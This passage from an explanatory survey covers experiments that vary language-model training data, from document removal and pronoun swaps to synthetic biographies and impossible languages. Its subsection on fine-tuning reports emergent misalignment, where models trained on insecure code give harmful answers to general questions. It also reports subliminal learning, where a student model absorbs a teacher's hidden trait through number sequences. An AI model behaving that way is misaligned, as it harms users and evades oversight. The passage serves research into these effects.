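| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 2.9% (6.1%) | 24.0% (37.3%) |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7B, 3,000–3,150 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy in all four cases, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always chose the most common object for the relation. Replacing the documents that contained either name suppressed learning completely.

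Accuracy on the control items, which were all the facts not targeted, hardly changed, so the edits didn't simply make the model worse at recalling facts. However, this control is weaker than it looks because it includes facts the model had known for some time and facts it didn't yet know, and both are harder to disturb than a fact the model is just learning. A stricter control would replace the same number of randomly chosen documents and test the same target facts. The choice of control matters little when the edit replaces 0.5% of the documents, but a great deal when it replaces 43.7%.

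Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that co-occurrences in the latest stretch of data contribute to learning a fact but aren't the only cause. They suggest that the model may also have learned from co-occurrences in earlier stretches, or connected the two names through a chain of documents. It may not need any document for some facts in the test set, such as "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari" and "Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester", because the subject's name contains the answer. A model that can use such clues will beat the baseline even if it has never seen the fact, so not all of the 30.7 to 66.5 points reflect knowledge from other documents.

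The complete suppression is also harder to interpret than the partial one. If no document in the stretch mentions Greece or Athens, the model misses the statement that Athens is the capital of Greece and everything else it could have learned about either place from the stretch. The result shows that the model needed some of these documents, but not which ones.

The reverse experiment gives cleaner evidence. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that the model would normally learn in the next stretch of training and moved the documents containing both names into the current stretch, replacing between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. The model then answered more questions about these facts correctly than it did after retraining on the original data, and far more than the baseline, while results on the control items again barely changed. Accuracy remained below 100%, although the model had learned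 all these facts by the next checkpoint in the original run.

Replacing a document about Greece and Athens with one about another country and its capital had about the same effect as replacing it with an unrelated document. The effect therefore depends on the particular pair of names, not on how often the corpus mentions capitals in general.

### Swapping pronouns in the corpus

The second study applied the idea of the Pythia experiment at an earlier stage of training. It used WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model has to decide which of the two people the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues selected the pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't.

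They then found documents that mentioned the professions in these pairs and changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender. One edit made pronouns feminine for professions with a male majority, and another made them masculine for professions with a female majority. A grammatical parser helped with words like "his", which becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

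After retraining, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and other pronouns narrowed in both models and for both groups of professions. The 1B model had the larger bias and improved more. Changing the pronoun in a prompt, as Kotek and colleagues did, can reveal such a bias in a trained model, while changing pronouns in the corpus and retraining shows that the corpus pronouns helped produce the bias.

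The edit changed pronouns regardless of whom they referred to. In a document about a developer and his wife's brother, it would have changed every masculine pronoun. The experiment therefore supports a claim about pronouns in documents that mention a profession, not the narrower claim about pronouns that refer to someone in that profession. The test sets were also small, with only 18 and 29 pairs for the 7B model. Since the measure is a difference, it can shrink either because the model gets worse at the stereotypical sentences or because it gets better at the others.

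### Questions without a pair of names

Nadkarni and colleagues used the search methods BM25 and DPR to find relevant documents for three sets of multiple-choice questions, because a question like "When you squeeze an air-filled party balloon, you increase its what?" doesn't contain two names whose co-occurrence a program could count. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. DPR uses trained networks to turn both texts into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. For each question that the model had just learned, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents with the highest scores.

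| Questions | Model | Original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Average accuracy fell in all twelve cases but stayed well above the 25% to 28% that a model would get by always choosing the most common answer option. The smallest drop, from 89.8% to 86.0%, is less certain than some of the others because it is an average over three runs, and the runs on the edited data had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

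BM25 always had the larger effect, perhaps partly because it finds more relevant documents. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents, and it rated those from BM25 as relevant more often. But BM25 also picked longer documents. The two methods replaced similar numbers of documents for most sets of questions, while BM25 replaced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens. A fair comparison would also have to match the amount of text.

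GPT-5 found enough information to answer the question in only 10% to 61% of the good matches it judged, depending on the questions and the method. This range includes the documents with both names from the first study. The removals therefore took out many documents that were merely on the same topic, and probably missed useful ones that the search ranked too low. Both errors make it risky to interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of knowledge that comes from elsewhere. Researchers could instead choose documents using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much each document affected an answer.

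### What else a removal changes

The effect of removing documents from a training corpus depends on what replaces them, just as the effect of overwriting an activation depends on the replacement value. If nothing replaces the documents, the model trains on less text, and if other documents do, their content is added to the corpus.

Large removals also change the mix of words and topics. Nadkarni and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two corpora use every token equally often and 1 if they have no tokens in common. It was at most 0.017 when they replaced documents containing both names, but reached 0.096 when they replaced documents containing either name. Small edits aren't always safer by this measure. One of the pronoun swaps changed only 0.6% of the tokens but had a divergence of 0.021, because all the changes fell on a handful of very common words.

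Removing a word from a corpus can also leave traces of it behind. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, 2024) point out that other words with the same stem may remain, and that a tokenizer may split them into some of the same pieces as the removed word. Removing all of these words could distort the corpus badly.

### Why nobody says "one hour was lasted by the meeting"

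Linguists have used retraining to study how English speakers learn that some verbs sound wrong in the passive. Speakers accept "The cup was dropped by a boy" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although hardly anyone tells them it is wrong. They also accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which they have probably never heard, so they can't be rejecting the "lasted" sentence just because they have never heard it.

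Leong and Linzen tested two explanations for how learners come to know that some verbs sound wrong in the passive. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often hears a verb in the active but hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. According to the affectedness hypothesis, the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change, such as "drop" in "She dropped the cup", but not "last" in "The meeting lasted an hour". In ordinary English, verbs that don't affect their objects also rarely occur in the passive, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Researchers can control the text a language model is trained on, which they can't do with everything a child hears over several years.

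They trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 100 million words of web text, roughly as many words as an English speaker has heard by adolescence. For each pair of sentences, they computed the passive drop, the log-probability of the active sentence minus that of the passive one. Averaged by verb, the models' passive drops correlated strongly with the drops in people's ratings (r = 0.91), so the text apparently contains enough evidence to learn the exceptions.

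To test entrenchment, they gave an ordinary verb the same ratio of active to passive uses as an exceptional one. In the original corpus, "last" had 723 active uses with an object and 4 passive ones, a ratio of about 181 to 1. "Drop" had 3,279 and 1,146, or about 3 to 1. They matched the ratio of "last" by deleting 26 of the active sentences with "drop" and all but 18 of the passive ones. They did the same for all twelve combinations of four ordinary verbs and three exceptional ones, and trained five models with different seeds on each edited corpus.

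The edited verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points in all twelve cases. The other verbs' passive drops didn't change significantly, so the models hadn't become worse at passives in general. But the edited verb's drop reached the exceptional verb's in only one case, and in that case partly because the exceptional verb's drop had unexpectedly fallen. Leong and Linzen conclude that relative frequency is one source of evidence among several.

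Passives that the filter missed may partly explain the failure to catch up. In a check of 500 likely passives, the filter missed about 5%. If it missed the same share for "drop", nearly 60 passive sentences stayed in the corpus in addition to the 18, and the true ratio of actives to passives was closer to 40 to 1 than to 181 to 1.

Under the entrenchment hypothesis, active sentences count as evidence against the passive. But this experiment left the active sentences almost untouched and removed passive ones, which are direct evidence that the passive is acceptable. A model that learned nothing about the passive from active sentences could still have rated the passive of "drop" lower after most examples of it were removed.

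To test affectedness, Leong and Linzen put an exceptional verb into sentences that originally used an ordinary one. In one edited sentence, a pilot who was worried about a bomb "lasted it into the water". They replaced 30% or 70% of the exceptional verb's active transitive sentences with these edited ones, keeping the total constant. The edited verbs' passive drop fell by an average of 1.25 points at 30% replacement and 2.53 at 70%, compared with less than 0.2 for unrelated verbs.

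The effect was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", probably because "last" mostly occurs without an object, as in "benefits that last longer". Replacing 70% of the uses that had an object changed only 9% of all uses of "last", compared with 37% for "cost" and 46% for "resemble".

A third experiment avoided the filter by adding an invented verb to the corpus. GPT-4o wrote active sentences in which the object was either strongly affected ("The thief robbed the jewelry store") or barely affected ("The property bordered the national park"). Leong and Linzen put the new verb into up to 2,000 of these sentences. The verb's passive drop increased with its frequency, as entrenchment predicts.

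The affectedness hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for a verb that appears in the training data only in sentences with strongly affected objects. The drop was larger, but Leong and Linzen still count this result as support for the hypothesis. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it may not be due to training, because they tested the models from the two conditions on different sentences. The evidence for affectedness therefore rests on the second experiment.

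### Learning from related sentences

A model can learn a grammatical construction without reading an example of it. In the phrase "a beautiful five days", the article "a" goes with a plural noun, which is otherwise ungrammatical in English. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained models on a corpus from which they had removed this construction. They replaced the removed sentences with unrelated ones to keep the corpus the same size. The models still showed knowledge of the construction. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) explain in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* that part of this knowledge can come from sentences like "six months is all I need", in which a plural quantity also functions as a single unit.

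Such sentences are indirect evidence for a construction. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models also use indirect evidence against one. Children sometimes say things like "Tom laughed me" and later stop, usually without anyone correcting them. On the entrenchment view, every ordinary use of "laugh" counts against the mistake. On the rival preemption view, "Tom made me laugh" counts especially, because it expresses what "Tom laughed me" would have meant. A learner who keeps hearing "made me laugh" where "laughed me" would have fitted concludes that "laughed me" is wrong.

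These views are hard to separate by observation because every sentence that counts toward preemption also counts toward entrenchment. Wang and colleagues separated them by editing a 26-million-word corpus of conversations between children and caregivers. It contained 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb, 99 of them in sentences like "Tom made me laugh". They removed these 99 sentences from one copy of the corpus and 99 other uses of "laugh" from a control copy, so the verb occurred equally often in both and only the kind of sentence removed differed.

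The experiment covered six verbs, with five seeds for each corpus. The measure was the average −log p per word on 100 sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary", none of which appeared in training. If preemption is right, models trained without "made me laugh" should assign these sentences higher probability than the control models do.

When sentences like "Tom made me laugh" were removed from the training corpus, the retrained models assigned lower probability to mistakes like "Tom laughed me" for most verbs. The removed sentences had apparently made these mistakes more acceptable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from verbs like "boil", which allow both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil", how similar the two constructions are, and then treated a verb's use in one as evidence that it could appear in the other.

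In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed such sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, and removed the same number of other sentences from the control corpus. The effect was now in the direction that preemption predicts, but weak. The models seem to learn something general from these sentences that they don't learn verb by verb.

Similarity with verbs like "boil" doesn't explain this second result well. In a further test, Wang and colleagues removed the sentences for verbs like "laugh" but kept those for verbs like "boil". The models could still learn that the constructions are similar, yet the effect was nearly as strong for most verbs.

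They looked for more evidence of similarity during training. Whenever a batch of training text contained a sentence like "Tom made me laugh", they measured how the loss on both constructions changed, and found that the changes were highly correlated. This is weaker evidence than the matched removals, because both sets of test sentences contain "laugh", and any training sentence with that word may make it more probable everywhere.

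### Choosing what to measure

The conclusion about preemption depends on what the researcher measures. Guo and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that language models show preemption. They trained an existing model further on examples of the correct construction and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct sentence and the mistaken one. Wang and colleagues object that this training directly raises the probability of the correct sentence, so the difference can grow even if the mistake becomes no less probable. When they applied a similar measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, but they showed the opposite when measured by the probability of the mistake alone.

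The passive drop is also a difference, so the same objection applies to the invented verb. Leong and Linzen's models gave higher scores to test sentences containing the verb when they were trained on more active sentences with it. The passive drop may have grown because scores rose more for active sentences than for passive ones, not because the models came to treat the passive as less acceptable.

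The results for individual verbs are also somewhat fragile. The corpus contained only 31 sentences of the critical kind for "sneeze" and 15 for "smile". In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues reduced all verbs to their basic form, so "laughed" and "laughing" became "laugh". When they kept the original forms and split words into smaller tokens, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed sign, while the pattern for the other four verbs stayed largely the same.

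Such checks are practical because each model takes only about an hour and a half on one processor. The tradeoff is that the models are small and trained on little text, and Wang and colleagues note that larger models or corpora might show stronger preemption.

Indirect evidence for a construction also has limits. Oba and colleagues added invented words to a corpus of 16 million words so that they could control exactly how often each one appeared and in what sentences. For example, after training on a sentence in which an invented person "is painting herself", the model should score "has devoted herself" higher than "has devoted himself" for the same person. They tested seven such rules with up to 100 added sentences per word.

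The models learned the rules when the added sentences were identical to the correct test sentences, though some rules took far more repetitions than others. When the added sentences had the same structure but different words, the models failed to learn some of the rules even after many examples. Sentences with a different structure, such as "judges her work", rarely helped.

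## Designing the process that generates the training data

A researcher can write the rules that generate the training text instead of editing existing text. When Leong and Linzen deleted passive uses of "drop", they changed little else, but nobody could list everything a model might learn about the passive from the remaining text. Changing a generating rule usually alters many statistics at once, but the experimenter knows exactly how the original and changed rules differ and can often calculate what an ideal learner would do with the data.

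Comparing models trained on data generated by two different rules measures the total effect of switching from one rule to the other. If the switch alters three statistics of the data, the researcher needs further rules that vary them separately to find out which of them mattered.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, where training stores the answer in the weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of training data that produce in-context learning.

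Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight images with number labels, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label or, if the character was among the eight examples, look the label up there.

Two tests distinguished these strategies. One used two characters that were not in the training data and randomly labeled them 0 and 1, so the model could get the answer only from the examples, and guessing would score 50%. The other used a character that appeared in training but not in the examples, so the model could get the label only from training.

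Natural text is bursty, meaning a rare word tends to occur several times close together. To imitate this, Chan and colleagues made sequences in which the ninth character also appeared three times among the examples. A second character appeared three times as well, so that picking the most common label wouldn't work. The more of these sequences the training data contained, the better the models learned from examples and the worse they remembered labels.

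Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If the generator draws eight examples at random from 1,600 characters, the ninth character is among them in only about 0.5% of sequences, so looking for it in the examples rarely helps. Looking there works at least 90% of the time if 90% of sequences are bursty.

With burstiness fixed at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also improved in-context learning. But it made each character 16 times rarer, so either change could explain the improvement. Chan and colleagues then rotated and mirrored the images to get 12,800 characters, which helped further. But symmetrical characters look the same after some of these changes, so they ended up with several labels. In a separate experiment, giving characters several labels improved in-context learning by itself.

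Most of these models gained one ability at the expense of the other, whereas large language models have both. Chan and colleagues therefore made some characters more common than others, with

p(r) ∝ 1/r^α

where r is a character's rank by frequency and α sets how unequal the frequencies are. This is a Zipfian distribution, and word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow it with α = 1. The second column of the table follows from the formula for 12,800 characters.

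| α | Share of the ten most common characters | In-context learning | Memory for the ten most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | High | None |
| 1 | 29% | High | High |
| 3 | 99.6% | Lost | Lower again |

At α = 1, a few characters are common enough for the model to memorise, while many are rare enough that it still benefits from looking at the examples. Chan and colleagues call the match with natural language a coincidence and note that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

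The conclusions also depend on the architecture. Recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence step by step, never learned from the examples when trained on the same data. In some transformers, the ability appeared early and then weakened as training continued, so testing a single checkpoint could misrepresent the data's effect.

### How many tasks a model needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a task simple enough to calculate the best possible answer. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model sees up to 16 examples of an input x and an output

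y = w·x + noise

and predicts y after each new x. During training, the generator picked w from a fixed set of M lists. The test used new lists.

There are two ideal strategies. A specialist assumes that w is one of the M training lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. A generalist assumes that w could be any list from a normal distribution, which leads to a method called ridge regression. With only one number per list, the two estimates are

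specialist = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / 2σ²)

generalist = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the training lists contain only the slopes 1 and −1, σ² is 0.25, and the model has seen one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The specialist estimates a slope of 0.96 and the generalist 0.4. If the true slope is 0.5, further examples push the specialist towards 1, the nearest slope it knows, and the generalist towards 0.5.

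With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the specialist and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they became more like the generalist. To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences per task. The additional data made the models more like the specialist when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and more like the generalist when there were 32,768 or more.

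That second result is surprising because the specialist has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so training should favour it at every value of M. To check whether the models were just failing to store thousands of lists precisely, Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with a specialist whose lists were deliberately blurred. Even with the blur tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks, this specialist did worse than the transformer. Stopping training too early didn't cause the change either, since training a smaller model four times as long didn't change its threshold.

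The threshold varied with the setup. In the smaller model, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It rose when each list had more numbers and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The experiment shows that the number of tasks can determine which strategy a transformer learns, but not how many tasks another model would need.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

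In their experiment with OLMo 2, Nadkarni and colleagues could only estimate which documents contained a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. A program gave each person a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, then wrote a six-sentence biography using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

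They trained a model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) with questions about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half. Because the people were fictional, the model couldn't have seen their names or the questions anywhere else.

The generator varied how each person's biography was written. The table gives the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

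| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings in random orders | 96.6% |

After training on one biography per person, the model could continue the biographies almost perfectly but rarely answer a question about them. A model with 682 million parameters did no better after seeing each person 1,350 times. Mixing up the order from person to person didn't help either, so the important variety was in the descriptions of the *same* person.

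Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to where the model stores a fact. They trained probes to predict each fact from the activations at different points in the biography. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to derive the employer from all the preceding text rather than from the name alone. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

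A probe alone wouldn't show that the model uses this information, but the model's answers to the questions fit the same explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and it was the only fact the model could often supply (33%).

Another remedy, besides variety, is to mix questions into the original training instead of adding them later. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography each. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. The effect of a document can therefore depend on how the corpus describes other people.

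### Shuffled words

A researcher can also generate a corpus by applying a rule to natural text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much word order contributes to the success of models like BERT. They shuffled the words within every sentence of a 16-gigabyte corpus of books and Wikipedia so that no word kept its place. They then trained RoBERTa models from scratch, using three seeds for each version of the corpus, and fine-tuned them on unshuffled sentences.

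On standard language tasks, models trained on the shuffled corpus scored on average only 3.3 points lower than those trained on the original. Models trained on a control corpus of words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes the information about which words share a sentence, scored 18 points lower. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models' success came largely from learning which words occur together.

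The models trained on shuffled text did much worse when tested without fine-tuning. The test was to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences where another noun stood between the subject and the verb. Accuracy was 91% after training on natural text and 59% after training on shuffled text, while guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences had evidently taught the shuffled-text models some of the word order they needed for the other tasks.

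The rule also kept more word order than it seemed to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a longer word stayed together in order, so the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. In short sentences, shuffling also leaves some neighbouring words side by side by chance.

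Even shuffling the tokens didn't remove every clue about position, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on random words from their own generator. The models' representations of position showed no structure when all sentences used the same word frequencies, but some structure appeared when short and long sentences used different frequencies, even though the words still had no meaningful order.

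They also tried harder tasks, such as deciding who a pronoun refers to. On most of these, the shuffled models scored 8.1 points lower on average, so the loss in the original study was small partly because its tests were easy. Researchers who know the rule that produced a corpus may still not know every statistic that the rule preserves.

### Impossible languages

Some linguists, most prominently Noam Chomsky, have argued that language models can learn real languages and languages no human could learn equally easily, so studying the models can't teach us anything about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by turning English into several "impossible" languages and training GPT-2 small on each, with five random seeds.

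Some of the languages shuffled each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule. Others reversed all or part of the sentence, starting from a marker placed at random. The English control for the reversed languages had the same marker in the same place, since an unpredictable marker makes any text harder to predict. In a third group, a marker for singular or plural came four words or tokens after the verb, while in the control it came directly after the verb.

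They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. English had a lower perplexity than any shuffled version throughout training. The differences were smaller for reversed sentences and very small for misplaced markers.

Perplexity can be misleading here because a random shuffle makes text less predictable for *any* learner. A sentence of ten different tokens has 10! possible orders, about 3.6 million. Choosing one at random adds at most ln(10!) = 15.1 nats of uncertainty, or 1.51 per token, which multiplies perplexity by at most 4.5. A fixed, reversible shuffle adds no uncertainty, so an ideal learner that knew the rule would do as well on the shuffled text as on English. A gap between the two therefore reveals something about the model. *Studies with impossible languages falsify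 LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages models find difficult are simply more complex or random. This is true of the random shuffle, but for fixed shuffles only the objection about complexity applies.

Kallini and colleagues also studied the misplaced markers by patching activations from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular subject. In all three languages, after about the third layer, information about number passed from the subject's position to the last position before the marker. The models learned the same solution for the unnatural rules as for the natural one, but later in training.

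This comparison also has a weakness, because "directly after the verb" is itself a fixed position. The experiment therefore compares a short distance with a longer one, rather than a rule about phrases with a rule about counting. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter, who similarly objects in the title that the study does not compare impossible languages with "constituency-based ones", whose rules depend on phrases.

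Two later studies tried other languages and reached different conclusions. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of the 12, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference wasn't significant. Real and altered languages were less clearly separated when compared across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three tokens.

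In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) tested nine languages and found that GPT-2 learned most impossible versions as easily as the originals, and some more easily. Their results may disagree with those of Yang and colleagues partly because they included mild changes, such as swapping the first and third tokens of a sentence, while Yang and colleagues used mainly shuffles, which were the hardest for GPT-2 in the original study. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model per dataset, so small differences between their learning curves could be noise. They report about 81 hours of computation at about an hour per run, which is just enough to train once on each of 81 datasets (six altered versions and three controls for each language).

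The original finding is best supported for thorough shuffling. The experiments don't show that GPT-2 distinguishes possible from impossible languages in general, and the choice of rule affects the results at least as much as the choice of language.

### Fine-tuning sets that differ in one property

Generating a whole corpus limits most researchers to small models. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less data, so they can test much larger models by varying a small, purpose-built dataset. Their conclusions are then about how the new data affect a model that has already learned a great deal.

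In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of those examples, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

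Two control sets narrowed down the cause:

| Code in the answers | Purpose stated in the request | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | None | Yes |
| Secure | None | No |
| Insecure | Educational | No |

Fine-tuning on secure code doesn't produce the effect, so training on code isn't sufficient to cause it. The educational set shows that training on insecure code isn't sufficient either. Its answers are similar to those in the first set, but the user asks for the insecure code instead of being given a hidden flaw. A natural interpretation is that the model learns something general about its own intentions from the first set, such as a willingness to harm the user.

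But the educational requests also contain a cue that the general questions lack. The model might have learned to misbehave only when that cue is present, and ordinary questions would not reveal this. Adding the educational wording to the general questions would test this possibility. If the answers stayed harmless, that would strengthen the interpretation based on intentions.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in the same year, a language model generates the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers prompt a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers. Although Cloud and colleagues filtered out overt traces of the trait, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.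 They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Gemma-3-4B.

The right control is a student trained on numbers from the same teacher without the cat prompt. The two generators then differ in only one instruction, so that instruction causes any difference between the students. But the experimenter can't tell which statistic of the numbers carries the trait. With shuffled text, by contrast, the change to the data is easy to describe.

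The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same model, which suggests that the numbers don't simply contain a hidden message about cats. The two-weight network, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how a shared start can matter. Suppose teacher and student both start at w = (0.5, 0.5), and the teacher then acquires a trait, a stronger response to x₁, moving its weights to (0.9, 0.5). The student trains only on the teacher's output for the input (1, 1), which is 1.4. Its weights rise equally to (0.7, 0.7), so its response to x₁ also grows, although it was never trained on x₁ alone.

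A student that starts at (1, 0.8) gives 1.8 for the same input. Training on the teacher's 1.4 lowers its weights to (0.8, 0.6), and its response to x₁ falls. More generally, if Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait, one small training step on an input x changes a student with the same start by η(x·Δ)x, where η is the step size. The extent of this change along Δ is proportional to

η(x·Δ)²

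which is never negative. With a different start, it can have either sign. Large networks aren't linear, so this explains why the starting point could matter without proving that the same thing happens in GPT-4o.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. If so, the student learns the trait from the numbers only when researchers fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Researchers can test this in open-weight models by changing the method, but they can't do so in the OpenAI models where the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't give details of how its service fine-tunes.

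### Small models and artificial data

The main objection to these experiments is that small models trained on artificial data may learn differently from large models trained on natural text. Some of the results support this objection. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold was about eight times as high in their standard model as in the smaller one, so it would be unsafe to extrapolate to a model thousands of times larger. They also point out that nobody knows how to divide a language corpus into tasks and count them. Chan and colleagues trained their models to label images, and leave open whether the results would be the same for models that predict the next word.

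The evidence for the biographies is better. Allen-Zhu and Li got similar results with the Llama architecture and with less formulaic biographies written by a language model. They later found the same pattern with biographies of 20 million people and a 1-billion-parameter model. They also report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed it in Llama-7B, a model already trained on natural text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies, partly because earlier work indicates that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do.

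Large models do answer questions about facts in their training data, whereas the models trained on one biography per person failed to. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this difference to the internet usually repeating a fact in many wordings and orders, as their varied biographies do. If they are right, a model trained on natural text should answer worse about facts that its corpus always states in the same words than about facts that occur equally often in different words. In their experiments, varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. A test on natural text would have to account for this effect, because a natural corpus contains many well-documented people.

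Half of the objection does not apply to emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, because researchers found them in large commercial models. But the fine-tuning data were still artificial. Ordinary data sets rarely consist entirely of insecure code or of numbers from a single teacher model, and mixing in other data could weaken or remove either effect.

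## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Retraining tests the effect of training data directly, but each test requires at least one new model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used about 5,700 hours of processor time to train 275 language models, although each had only 67 million parameters. For a commercial model thousands of times larger, even one such comparison may cost too much. Researchers therefore often estimate what retraining would show, using methods that each rely on an assumption in place of the intervention. They can compare cases that already occur in the corpus, use a model's gradients to calculate how it would respond to different data, or look for places where ordinary training happened to create the conditions of an experiment.

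### Adjusting for a confounder

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model answers a question correctly because the question's subject and its answer appear together in the corpus. Call a question treated if they do. The subject's fame is a confounder, as with the cities earlier. Back-door adjustment compares treated and untreated questions within each level z of the confounder, then weights the levels by how common they are:

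P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over z

The table gives an invented case in which half of the questions are about common subjects and half about rare ones.

| Subjects | Right answers if treated | Right answers if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rare | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The true effect is 0.10 in both subject groups, but common subjects make up 80% of the treated questions and only 20% of the untreated ones. The model gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 of the treated questions right and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 of the untreated ones, a difference of 0.40. Weighting each subject group by one half, as the formula requires, gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the difference between them is the true effect of 0.10.

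Matching reaches the same result by pairing each treated question with an untreated one about an equally common subject. Both methods need treated and untreated cases at every level of the confounder. The two-weight network's original corpus didn't meet this condition, so no adjustment could have separated the effects of x₁ and x₂.

### Co-occurrence and BERT's answers

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used these methods to study how BERT and similar models fill the gap in sentences like "Barack Obama was born in ___". They tested three hypotheses:

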